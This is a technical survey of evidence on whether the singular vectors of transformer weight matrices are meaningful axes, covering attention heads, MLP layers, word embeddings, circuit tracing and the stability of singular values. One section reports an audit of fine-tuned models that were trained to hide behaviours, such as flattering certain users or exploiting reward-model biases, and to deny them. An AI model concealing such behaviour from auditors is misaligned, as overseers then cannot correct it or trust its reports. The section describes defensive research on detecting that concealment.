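ℓ̃ⱼ is positive whenever key j gets more than an equal share of the attention, because the exponential of ℓⱼ then exceeds the average exponential of the other scores, which is at least the exponential of their average. The formula for ℓ splits ℓ̃ⱼ over singular pairs if s is replaced by sⱼ minus the average of the other keys. This subtraction also removes anything that all the keys have in common.

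They measure the sparsity of the resulting list of terms v₁, …, vₙ by

S(v) = (average of |vₖ|)² / (average of vₖ²).

S is 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/n if only one is nonzero, so a lower S means a sparser list. A low S means little without a control, though, because random directions also give values well below 1. If the singular values are equal and the tokens' components along the singular vectors are independent Gaussian numbers, S is about 4/π², or 0.41, because a product of two such numbers is often close to zero and occasionally large. Unequal singular values lower S further.

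Their other measure is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. It can be low even when the list isn't sparse, because some terms are negative and a single large positive term can exceed the total. For example, the terms 5, 4, −3 and −2 add up to 4, so the first term alone reaches the total, but S is 0.91.

### The indirect-object task in Pythia and GPT-2

The prediction held in the toy model with visible features. After training, an input containing one of the head's feature pairs produced one large term, and its size followed the product of the two features' strengths. Inputs without any of these features did not produce this sparse pattern.

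For a real model, Franco and colleagues used Pythia-160M and the task of completing a sentence with its indirect object. In their prompt, Simon and Andrew are at a restaurant, and the text ends as Simon is about to give someone a basketball, so the right answer is "Andrew". They examined 12 heads that earlier work had found to be involved in this task, each on the pair of tokens relevant to its role. One group of heads, for instance, attends from the end of the prompt to "Andrew".

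The average S over these heads fell during training, much as S had in the toy model. By the end, one to four singular pairs were usually enough to reach the relative attention. Some heads stayed less sparse, perhaps because they respond to more features. Franco and colleagues tested the trained GPT-2 on 128 prompts with different names, objects and sentence patterns. The number of pairs needed varied from head to head but was small in most cases. GPT-2 doesn't use rotary position encoding and Pythia does, so the result isn't limited to one way of encoding position.

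In Pythia, the largest terms often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values, the opposite of what we would expect if a few very large singular values made the list sparse. Franco and colleagues also rotated U and V at random while keeping the singular values, and the fall in S during training disappeared. The fall therefore depends on the trained directions and can't be explained by the spectrum or the rank alone.

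The control is weaker evidence on whether the singular vectors are the best directions. Rotating U and V while keeping the singular values produces a different QK matrix, so the control compares the trained head with an artificial one that has the same spectrum, rather than comparing two sets of axes for the same head. "Randomly rotating" U and V could mean rotating them through the whole residual stream or only within the head's own subspace. A rotation through the whole stream would also change which parts of the tokens the head reads, so the sparsity might vanish because the head was reading the wrong subspace, regardless of the axes chosen within it.

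Other splits leave the head unchanged. For one token pair, let pₖ = √σₖ (uₖ · r) and qₖ = √σₖ (vₖ · s̃), where s̃ is the key minus the average of the others. The relative attention is then p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …, and rotating p and q together changes the terms but not their sum. If the new first axis points along p, every other coordinate of p is zero, so the first term equals the entire relative attention. For example, if p = (2, 1) and q = (1, 2), the two singular pairs contribute 2 each, while axes along (2, 1) and (1, −2) contribute 4 and 0.

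So for any single token pair, some other split is at least as sparse as the SVD, and the Pythia experiment has only one token pair per head. The singular vectors do have the advantage that the weights determine them before anyone chooses a prompt. A fair comparison would need another split that also stays fixed across prompts. The 128 GPT-2 prompts would suit such a comparison, but Franco and colleagues report neither a rotated control nor another split for them.

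A sparse split also doesn't show that singular vectors match features, because such a match predicts sparsity but isn't required for it. For example, in the decomposed language model, the query direction for "to be" and its two key directions form a matrix with a single singular pair. The split then has only one nonzero term, even though the right singular vector mixes two features. Franco and colleagues accept that in real models some singular vectors may point in directions where many features cluster.

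### Tests on word vectors

No published blind test appears to compare the singular vectors of attention or MLP matrices with rotations of those vectors within the same subspace. The closest evidence comes from word embeddings, the tables of word vectors that older and much shallower networks such as word2vec learn. Such a table is a trained weight matrix, and PCA is an SVD of the table after subtracting the average vector.

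Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional word vectors and tested their axes with a word intruder task. A rater sees four words from one end of an axis and a fifth from elsewhere, and has to pick out the fifth. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Human raters found the intruder for 31% of the ends of the original axes and 42% of the ends of the ICA axes. Most ICA axes have a theme at only one end, so even a very good set of axes would score far below 100%.

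Musil and Mareček tested PCA only with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the rater. It found the intruder for 27% of the ends of PCA axes, compared with 28% for the original coordinates and 46% for ICA. The singular vectors therefore did no better than coordinates with no particular meaning. But the PCA score is an average over all 512 axes. They think PCA scored badly because it puts as much information as possible into the first few axes and leaves mostly noise in the rest. The first few might do much better on their own.

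Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, made a more even comparison that includes varimax. They rescaled 300-dimensional word vectors to have the same variance in every direction and compared four rotations of the result. Their score is higher when the top words of an axis are closer to one another than to an intruder:

| Axes | Score |
|---|---|
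| ZCA (stays as close as possible to the original coordinates) | 1.04 |
| PCA | 1.13 |
| varimax | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

All the rules choose axes in the same space, so the differences come only from the axes. Both rules that look for non-Gaussian directions beat PCA. No human judged these lists. The score relies on distances between word vectors, but neither rule optimises the score directly.

The ICA axes also recurred across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues took vectors trained separately on English and five other languages, matched the axes and used them to translate words. In one collection, the first guess was right for 19.5% of words with ICA axes and 0.9% with PCA axes. In another, whose vectors had already been aligned across languages, the figures were 43.3% and 2.1%.

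Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, views singular vectors more favourably. For each pair of words, Zobnin multiplies the two words' coordinates on an axis together, then multiplies the result by the dot product of the words' vectors. The axis's score is the sum over all pairs. An axis scores highly if similar words have similar coordinates on it. The total score over all axes is the same for every rotation, but the SVD concentrates as much of it as possible in the first few axes.

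This measure favours singular vectors by construction. If W is the table of word vectors, the score of an axis q is qᵀ(WᵀW)²q, which is σₖ⁴ for the k-th right singular vector. An axis can therefore score highly because words vary a lot along it, even if it mixes several topics. In the earlier example of four school tests, the general factor would score higher than verbal ability.

Zobnin's result on retraining is stronger evidence. Two models trained on the same Russian text had largely the same words at the ends of their first singular axes, but quite different words at the ends of their original coordinates. Later singular axes were less stable because their singular values were too close together. This is compatible with the failure of PCA across languages, because two models of the same text have nearly the same variances, so PCA gives them nearly the same leading axes. Different languages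 share topics, but a topic may account for more variance in one language than in another, which changes how PCA mixes them.

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park et al. (2017) also used rules from factor analysis to rotate two common kinds of word vectors. They found the rotated vectors more interpretable than both the originals and sparse vectors with more dimensions. The rotation kept the vectors as useful as before, whereas earlier methods had made word vectors less useful by forcing them to be sparse.

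It is unclear how far this carries over to a transformer's inner matrices, whose rows don't correspond to words as an embedding table's do. For the activations of language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives, including SAEs, at steering models and detecting concepts, but sometimes beat SAEs at locating where a model represents something. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and these may differ from the singular vectors of the weights.

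### Choosing directions by their kurtosis over the vocabulary

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* applies a rule of this kind to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Its method, ROTATE, multiplies a neuron's weight vector by the unembedding and measures the kurtosis of the resulting token scores. Neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts tend to have high kurtosis. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In a later OLMo model, kurtosis was close to the Gaussian value before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

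For a neuron with weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

−λ log(1 + K(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where z lists the token scores of v, K is their kurtosis minus 3, and λ is a constant. The first term favours directions that single out a few tokens. The other terms keep v close to w, since otherwise the search could settle on any sparse direction, whether or not the neuron has anything to do with it. After finding one direction, which the paper calls a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times. One neuron, for example, has separate channels for "until", for negation and for waiting.

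Unlike varimax, which rotates a whole set of axes together, ROTATE moves one vector at a time by a reflection. A reflection can turn a vector into any other of the same length, so ROTATE searches over directions near w. A neuron's channels overlap, with an average cosine of about 0.22 in absolute value under the best-balanced settings. A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons, so 50 channels per neuron would give about 460,000 directions in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. In this respect, ROTATE is closer to the view that no basis has enough axes than to a search for a better basis.

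To test the channels, a language model described each one using its top tokens and some text that activates it. It then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't. A channel counts as faithful if its neuron responds significantly more strongly to the sentences that fit. The comparison used the 15 SAE directions closest to each neuron's weights, once with existing descriptions and once with descriptions written in the same way as for the channels. These are the shares of faithful directions for 100 neurons per layer:

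| Method | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE, new descriptions | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SAE, existing descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| chance | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The channels clearly carry information about what the neurons respond to, even though ROTATE finds them without running the model. They also cover more of each neuron's behaviour than the SAE directions do. Given a text that activates the neuron and five descriptions, a judge model picked the matching channel 49 to 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 49% for the SAE directions. But the SAEs learned to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons, so they aren't the strongest possible baseline.

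Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights drove its activation towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on others. Part of this difference would appear even with poorly chosen channels, because each text is assigned to the channel that has the largest dot product with it, and removing that channel tends to have a larger effect than removing another. The method's stability is more reassuring. In runs on 50 neurons with different random starting points, the average cosine between matching channels was 0.9.

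FastICA, a standard ICA algorithm that also looks for high kurtosis, failed on the same task. In Gemma it scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for matching texts to channels, about what guessing would achieve. This doesn't contradict its success with word vectors, because it was used differently here. It was given the embeddings of the tokens most and least similar to a neuron's weights and looked for directions that are non-Gaussian across those tokens, but nothing kept those directions close to the neuron. Its failure suggests that high kurtosis alone isn't enough to find the parts of a neuron.

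The paper did not compare ROTATE's channels with singular vectors, so its results don't show whether the channels are better. Including singular vectors would also require changing the faithfulness test, which checks what activates one neuron, because a singular vector of an MLP matrix usually involves many neurons.

ROTATE also relies on the vocabulary to identify meaningful directions, so it can't find directions that the model uses but that affect no particular group of tokens, such as those that track position or regulate the model's confidence. The paper acknowledges this, and its main tests use layers chosen partly because their weights project well onto the vocabulary.

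### Varimax on CLIP embeddings

Before comparing rotations, one can test whether a space has any preferred axes at all. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test and applies it to CLIP's image embeddings. Karl Rohe, a co-author, had helped show when varimax recovers true factors.

They put the image vectors in a table, compute its SVD and describe each image by its coordinates on the leading singular vectors. They then apply a different random rotation to each image's coordinates, which preserves only their length. This scatters the radial streaks that varimax detects, whereas applying the same rotation to every image would only turn them. If the space has no preferred directions, the highest varimax score should be about the same before and after the separate rotations.

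The real score was far above the scrambled ones for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, but not for images of pure noise passed through the same network (p = 0.81). The streaks therefore come from what the photographs show, not from CLIP's architecture or weights alone. Researchers could run the same test on the output singular vectors of an attention head, using one row of token scores per vocabulary item, to check whether the head has preferred axes before trying to interpret them.

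Zhao and colleagues then used varimax to rotate the leading singular vectors into 50 concepts and compared two of these with their unrotated counterparts. The concept they chose by hand showed butterflies feeding on flowers, while its counterpart mixed furniture with animals. The one they picked at random showed screws, while its counterpart mixed screws with knitwear. These examples favour rotation, but there are only two, and the people judging knew which concepts were rotated. The singular vectors also come from image embeddings rather than a weight matrix.

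Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds images from 38.1% to 60.7% by removing rotated concepts about backgrounds. As a control, they kept all 50 concepts, which gave 39.0%. Any rotation of the 50 directions gives the same result if none is removed, so this control can't show whether one set of axes is better than another. Gentile and colleagues had removed unrotated singular vectors of CLIP's attention weights and gained 22.7 points on the same group, close to the 22.6 points that Zhao and colleagues gained. The two studies edited different parts of CLIP and started from different accuracies, so the match may be a coincidence. Removing rotated and unrotated directions from the same matrix would show whether the rotation helps.

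## Whether the model computes along singular directions

Comparing word lists tests whether people can interpret a set of axes. To test whether the model uses those axes, researchers change the weights or activations along a singular vector and measure how the output changes. Most of these experiments find an effect, but interpreting it requires a comparison with the same change along other axes. If a head uses the plane spanned by two singular vectors, deleting either vector will change the output, but so will deleting almost any other direction in the plane.

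### Deleting one direction from GPT-2

Millidge and Black returned to head 3 in layer 22 of GPT-2-medium, the head with no overall topic. They deleted one singular pair at a time by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from its OV matrix, then gave the model a prompt for which "fire" was the strongly expected next word. Deleting the pair for fire lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than deleting other pairs, while deleting the pair for ice raised it. A single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many heads and layers contribute to it.

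The only controls were other singular vectors of the same head. Deleting a pair removes everything the head writes along u. If y is the head's output and w is the unembedding vector for "fire", the token's score falls directly by

(u · y)(u · w),

ignoring normalisation and the one remaining block. Millidge and Black labelled u as the fire vector because u · w was large, so vocabulary projection already predicts a large drop. Any other output direction can be deleted in the same way. The one that lowers the score most lies halfway, in angle, between y and w, whether or not it is a singular vector. The experiment therefore supports using token lists to predict effects in late layers, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are the units the head works with.

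### Signals from one head to another

A head can also write a signal that only a later head uses, and the direction of that signal may have no readable token list. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) looked for such signals in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. Earlier work had found a chain of heads that solves this task. A duplicate-token head detects that one name occurs twice, and four inhibition heads pass this information on. A mover head then attends less to the repeated name and copies the other one.

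To measure how strongly one head writes to the directions another reads, Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score. It is the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of their sizes. With whole matrices, heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues instead scored each singular pair of the earlier head separately. For a pair σuvᵀ and a later head with QK matrix Ω, the singular value cancels, leaving

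‖uᵀΩ‖ / ‖Ω‖,

which measures how strongly the later head's query side reads the direction u. In each inhibition head, one or two of the 64 pairs now stood out. The highest score in head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) was five standard deviations above that head's average.

This is some of the best evidence for the singular axes themselves. The SVD of head 8.6 uses no information about the mover head, yet one of its singular vectors lies close to what the mover head reads. If the mover head read a single direction from this 64-dimensional space, randomly chosen axes would produce an outlier that large less than 1% of the time. However, a singular vector that mixed two features equally would have a cosine of 0.71 with each and stand out just as clearly.

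Heads don't always communicate mainly through one singular pair. The duplicate-token head uses two to communicate with the inhibition heads, and Merullo and colleagues found no outlying pair between a previous-token head and the induction head that uses its output. In Pythia-160M, though, an inhibition head again communicated mainly through one pair.

They then edited the weights. Their inhibition score is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring pair from one inhibition head usually lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14%. When they kept only that pair in each inhibition head, the score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the pair with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. The top-scoring pairs therefore carry much of the signal, but far from all of it.

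In another test, they replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one of its output singular vectors. Changing the multiple made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which was correct. The vector thus carries information about position rather than particular names. Random heads and unrelated singular vectors did not have this effect.

The closest they came to testing another set of axes was an activation patching experiment. They took two nearly identical prompts with different answers and copied the activation along the inhibition directions from one run into the other. They compared the outcome with figures that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had reported for GPT-2 small:

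| What was copied | Reduction in preference for the original answer | Prompts where the answer switched |
|---|---|---|
| baseline of Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
| singular directions of the inhibition heads | 97.5% | 35% |
| direction trained by gradient descent | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The trained direction did only slightly better than the singular directions, which nobody had optimised for the task. But it did better on both measures, so the singular directions aren't the best for controlling this behaviour. The comparison is inexact because one method copied directions from several heads and the other trained a single vector.

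A second task is a clearer case where the subspace matters but the choice of axes within it doesn't. The model reads a list of objects, then a second list with one missing, and must name the missing object. With more than two objects, no single inhibition direction could move the mover head's attention to every item, so Merullo and colleagues varied three directions together. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the head attend to different positions in the list, with wedge-shaped regions for the items in the middle. Moving the activations into a suitable region raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%, though choosing the region required knowing where the right answer was. Any three axes spanning the same space would reach the same points, and the wedges don't follow the singular axes.

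### Tracing circuits through singular vectors

Merullo and colleagues relied on heads whose roles were already known. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) developed a procedure to find the connections between heads from activations. When a head attends strongly to a token, they split the attention score into one term per singular pair. They treat the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. The singular vectors of the signal terms span a small subspace, so Franco and Crovella can check which earlier heads wrote to it and repeat the procedure for those heads.

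On 256 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small's heads typically used 20 or fewer of their 64 singular vector pairs, and often only two or three. This number is low partly because positive and negative terms cancel. Heads also tended to use the same pairs across prompts, which is more informative than the low count. A previous-token head mostly used a single pair, and inhibition head 8.6 used about six. The duplicate-token head used a wide range, as expected for a head that compares whole tokens.

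This consistency is better evidence for the singular axes than results for a single token pair. But if a head uses the same small subspace on every prompt, other fixed axes adapted to that subspace would also recur. Franco and Crovella themselves expect a feature to usually be spread over a few singular vectors instead of matching one exactly.

To test their connections, they took the part of an earlier head's output that lay in the signal subspace and either subtracted it or added it a second time. Subtracting it almost always reduced the model's preference for the right name, while adding it increased that preference. These edits changed the stream vectors very little. When they altered only the input to the later head, the cosine between the old and new vectors was generally above 0.999.

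As a control, they repeated the changes with an equal number of the later head's other singular vectors, which their rule had classified as noise. This tests whether the rule selects the right subspace, but it can't test whether the singular vectors are the right axes within it, because subtracting everything in a subspace has the same effect whichever axes describe it.

Franco and Crovella (2025) made the goal more precise in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that an attention head would not have attended to a token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. In the successor method, ACC++, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*) define a candidate signal as whatever one earlier component writes along one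 singular vector. They rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold.

ACC++ found much smaller circuits than its predecessor. For the indirect-object task, the average number of connections fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most signals used only one singular direction. The method also handles rotary position encoding by rotating the token vectors instead of the weights, so each head has a single QK matrix to decompose.

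ACC++ uses only singular vectors, so the number of directions per signal can't show that they are the natural axes. For one component and token, a single freely chosen direction would always be enough, so the result shows only that directions fixed in advance by the weights often do nearly as well.

The researchers also had a language model describe each signal based on texts where it was strong. They counted a signal as interpretable if a judge matched the description to such texts significantly more often than to random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. The largest model had the lowest share, so results from GPT-2 may not hold for other models.

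*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also reports a small subspace with a large effect. It finds that a one-dimensional "core" governs subject–verb agreement in three sizes of GPT-2, and that toggling it steers the model between singular and plural. Because a one-dimensional subspace has only one direction, up to sign, the only question is whether that direction matches a singular vector.

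### Learning which directions a task needs

*Beyond Components* trains a mask that selects singular directions throughout GPT-2 small, rather than tracing connections between heads. It first includes the biases, the learned constants that a layer adds after multiplying by its weights. Adding an entry of 1 to every input vector makes the biases an extra row or column of the weight matrix, so an SVD of this augmented matrix covers the whole linear operation. The rank of a QK matrix remains 64, and the rank of an OV matrix can rise to 65.

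Each singular pair gets a mask value m between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the pair receives m times the activation from the real prompt plus (1 − m) times the activation from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. For QK matrices, m simply scales the pair. Training leaves the model's weights unchanged and chooses the mask values that minimise

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σₖ mₖ,

where p is the original model's prediction and p_M the masked model's. The KL divergence measures how much the two predictions differ. The second term, an L1 penalty, pushes mask values towards zero.

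Ahmad, Joshi and Modi tested this on three tasks: the indirect-object task, completing a pair of years so that the second is later, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy before and after | Same answer as original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.79, 0.70 | 77% |
| later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 33% |
| pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.77, 0.75 | 86% |

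Removing nearly 97% of the directions lowered accuracy on the pronoun task by only two points, which is impressive. In the year task, the masked model gave the original model's answer only a third of the time. Many years can be correct, so this low agreement rate may exaggerate the damage, but it hardly supports the paper's description of the impact as minimal.

Keeping the directions with the largest singular values, or a random selection, gave a much higher KL divergence than the trained mask did, but neither baseline had been trained on the task. A fairer control would be to train a mask in the same way on rotated axes of the same matrices. Learned axes would be a stronger baseline than random rotations, which would again be weak. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a new basis by gradient descent, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* decomposes weights of GPT-2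 small into learned parts. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that keeping the singular vectors fixed may be too restrictive and suggests letting them move slightly during training.

The mask exposed a direction that looked meaningful but didn't help the model choose between "he" and "she". The top output vector of head 7 in layer 11 has "herself", "her" and "she" among its top tokens, and its singular value of 22 is more than twice that of the other gender directions listed. But its average activation was nearly the same on prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774), and training reduced its mask value almost to zero. A direction with similar tokens in head 9 of layer 10 averaged −0.27 for men and 0.65 for women, and the mask kept it. The first direction may have some other function.

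The researchers also changed the model's pronouns by replacing the activations along the gender directions with their average for the opposite gender. They then multiplied the strength of these directions by various factors:

| Amplification | "he" changed to "she" | "she" changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

At their natural strength, the directions therefore flipped most answers one way but very few the other way, and complete control required amplifying them. The experiment also added the change to the final residual stream, just before the unembedding, instead of inside the heads. There, any large enough vector that raises the logit of "she" and lowers that of "he" would change the answer, so the amplified results mostly confirm what the directions' token lists already showed. The result without amplification is good evidence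 that these directions together carry much of the gender signal on masculine prompts.

### The nonlinear function in an MLP layer

In an attention head, the contributions of singular pairs to a QK score or an OV output simply add up. This isn't true across an MLP layer, where a nonlinear function separates W_in from W_out. For example, suppose W_in has two singular pairs that act on two neurons. An input along v₁ sends (2, 2) to the neurons and an input along v₂ sends (1, −1). With a ReLU, the effect of v₂ depends on what else is present:

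| Rest of the input | Neurons without v₂ | Neurons with v₂ | Change due to v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v₁ | (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| −v₁ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The direction v₂ thus has no fixed effect on the neurons or on what W_out writes to the residual stream. This is true even though the singular vectors are orthogonal, because the ReLU acts on each neuron's total input, and both pairs of singular vectors contribute to that total for both neurons.

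*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* describes "detector-effector units", each of which is one singular pair of a single MLP matrix and so does not include the nonlinear function. For W_out, the detector is a pattern of neuron activity and the effector is a direction written to the residual stream. For W_in, the detector is a direction in the stream, but the effector is a pattern of neuron inputs that still has to pass through the nonlinear function. No single unit therefore links a direction in the incoming stream to a direction in the outgoing stream for all inputs.

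The paper uses Subspace Contribution Analysis to measure each unit's direct causal contribution to the predictions of GPT-2 models, which can identify the units that matter on particular inputs. It mainly compares against SAEs and similar methods, not other axes of the same MLP matrices, so strong contributions wouldn't by themselves favour the singular axes. The mask in *Beyond Components* also treats W_in and W_out separately, with the nonlinear function still between them.

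One way to include the activation function is to analyse one input at a time. For each input, a ReLU keeps some neurons and sets the rest to zero, so the layer acts like the matrix W_out D W_in, where D is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* extends this idea to the activation functions and attention of current model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The SVD of the resulting matrix covers the full computation, but only for that input.

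### Layers that eigenvectors describe exactly

Changing the architecture can remove the problem. A bilinear layer has no ReLU or similar function. Instead, each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, (aᵢ · x)(bᵢ · x). If neuron i writes an amount cᵢ along some output direction, the layer's total output in that direction is

Σᵢ cᵢ (aᵢ · x)(bᵢ · x) = xᵀBx,

where B is a symmetric matrix computed from the weights. Its eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … are mutually orthogonal, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give

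xᵀBx = Σₖ λₖ (eₖ · x)².

This formula holds for every input, so the eigenvectors describe the nonlinear computation and not just one of the matrices beside it. In bilinear layers trained on toy tasks, images and language, researchers found interpretable low-rank structure in these eigenvectors. They also used the eigenvectors to build adversarial examples, detect overfitting and find small language-model circuits from the weights alone. The method requires bilinear layers, and each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors.

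An exact description can still mix features. Consider a neuron that multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, to check whether both are present. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which give

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Both expressions are correct, but "x₁ times x₂" is surely the more natural description of what the neuron does. The eigenvectors combine the two features into a sum and a difference, much as the SVD did with French and Spanish. Bilinear layers therefore solve the problem of the nonlinear function but don't determine which axes to use.

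### Using the top direction to audit fine-tuned models

Researchers can also apply the SVD to the change in a matrix during fine-tuning, W_after − W_before. This change is often much simpler than the matrix itself, particularly with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that restricts the change to a low rank. In 2026, a group of researchers tried to find hidden behaviours this way in AuditBench, a set of 56 language models made with LoRA. Each model has one of 14 unusual behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to certain users, and was trained further to deny it.

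Most of the weight changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so in these matrices the top pair accounts for at least half of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers guessed that the top pair carried the hidden behaviour and that the weaker pairs carried the training to conceal it. They kept only the top pair of each change, added it to the original model, and gave the resulting model 15 prompts meant to make it reveal the behaviour. They then gave its answers to GPT-5, which generated ten guesses at the behaviour. An attempt succeeded if at least one guess was right.

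The method succeeded 85 to 98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, it succeeded 18 to 38% of the time, no better than prompting the unmodified models, which worked about 40% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the test, which depends on the model being able to describe its own behaviour. Even before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones only 10.5%. The document-trained models' weight changes also had stable ranks closer to 1. When one pair of singular vectors makes up nearly the whole change, the choice of axes hardly matters, because there is essentially one input direction and one output direction to find. When the stable rank is higher, the behaviour and its concealment may be spread over several pairs.

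The researchers had no direct evidence that the top pair held the behaviour and the others the concealment. They also didn't test other rank-one parts of the changes or try scaling down the whole change, which might also weaken the concealment. Another trial suggests that the method depends on one behaviour being dominant. It used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in the systems that score its answers, and this model's weight changes had much higher stable ranks. GPT-5 identified none of the biases with only the top pair, and three with either the top two pairs or the top three. With the top three, it also worked out that the model was exploiting its scoring systems.

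## What singular values say about importance and stability

The researchers who audited fine-tuned models kept only the top singular pair of each weight change. Choices like this use the size of a singular value as a measure of the pair's importance. They also rely on the value's distance from neighbouring values, which determines how firmly the matrix fixes the pair's directions. But a direction can matter a great deal to the model even if the SVD barely distinguishes it from its neighbours.

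### Why close singular values mix their vectors

When two singular values are equal, as in the earlier example of two feature pairs of strength 24, applying the same rotation to the two output vectors and the two input vectors gives another valid SVD. The matrix determines the plane spanned by the input vectors, the plane spanned by the output vectors, and the map between them, but it doesn't determine a particular set of axes within either plane.

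Exact ties between singular values almost never occur in a trained matrix, but near ties cause a similar problem. The singular vectors of the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) lie along the axes. If we change both zeros to 0.1, the singular values change only slightly, to 10.06 and 9.84, but the vectors rotate by about 32 degrees. With 5 in place of 9.9, the same change rotates them by about 1 degree. For a symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d), the vectors lie at an angle θ to the axes, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − d), so the rotation depends on the size of b relative to the gap a − d.

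We also have little reason to prefer the first matrix's singular vectors to other axes. If we describe the undisturbed version with axes at 45 degrees instead, the middle matrix has 9.95 on its diagonal and 0.05 off it. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries gives an error of only 0.5% of the matrix's size.

Wedin's theorem extends this to any matrix. Let W̃ = W + E be the disturbed matrix, and let Δ be the smallest difference between any of the top r singular values of W and any of the remaining singular values of W̃. Then

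sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/Δ,

where θ is the largest angle between the old and new spaces of the top r vectors, on either side, and ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) applies the bound to a single training step. In the two examples above, it allows turns of at most 38 degrees and 1.1 degrees. The version in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) needs only the gap in the original matrix, but it requires this gap to exceed ‖E‖. It therefore gives no guarantee in the first example, where both are 0.1.

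The theorem limits how far a space turns, and a space can be stable even when the vectors in it aren't. If the singular values are 10, 9.9 and 5, a disturbance of size 0.1 turns the plane of the first two singular vectors by at most about 1.2 degrees, even if the vectors turn much further within that plane. For an individual vector from the middle of the ranking to be stable, its singular value needs a gap on both sides, as in the bounds of *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016).

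Wedin's bound covers the worst case, and random noise usually changes singular subspaces less. For a low-rank matrix with Gaussian noise, *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) changes the term that depends on the gap, replacing ‖E‖ with a quantity that grows mainly with the square root of the rank. For an attention head of rank 64 in a 768-dimensional stream, with noise of variance one, this lowers the numerator from about 55 to about 8, leaving aside constants. The singular value must still be well above the noise.

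Researchers know a model's weights exactly, so "noise" here means changes they would not expect to alter the model's concepts, such as a few more training steps, a different order of training data or rounding to fewer digits. Rounding errors may behave like random noise. Fine-tuning changes often concentrate in a few directions, so the worst-case bound is safer for them.

### The gaps in trained attention heads

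A reader of Millidge and Black's post raised this problem for GPT-2-medium. In the post's plot of one OV matrix's spectrum, nearly all the singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. Such a matrix would roughly copy one subspace onto another, and its singular vectors would be arbitrary within those subspaces. Millidge and Black agreed that close values make the vectors unstable, but replied that their plot was misleading. It continued past 64 values, the matrix's maximum rank, and the drop to almost zero made the earlier values look alike. When they cut the plot off at 64, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause the problem.

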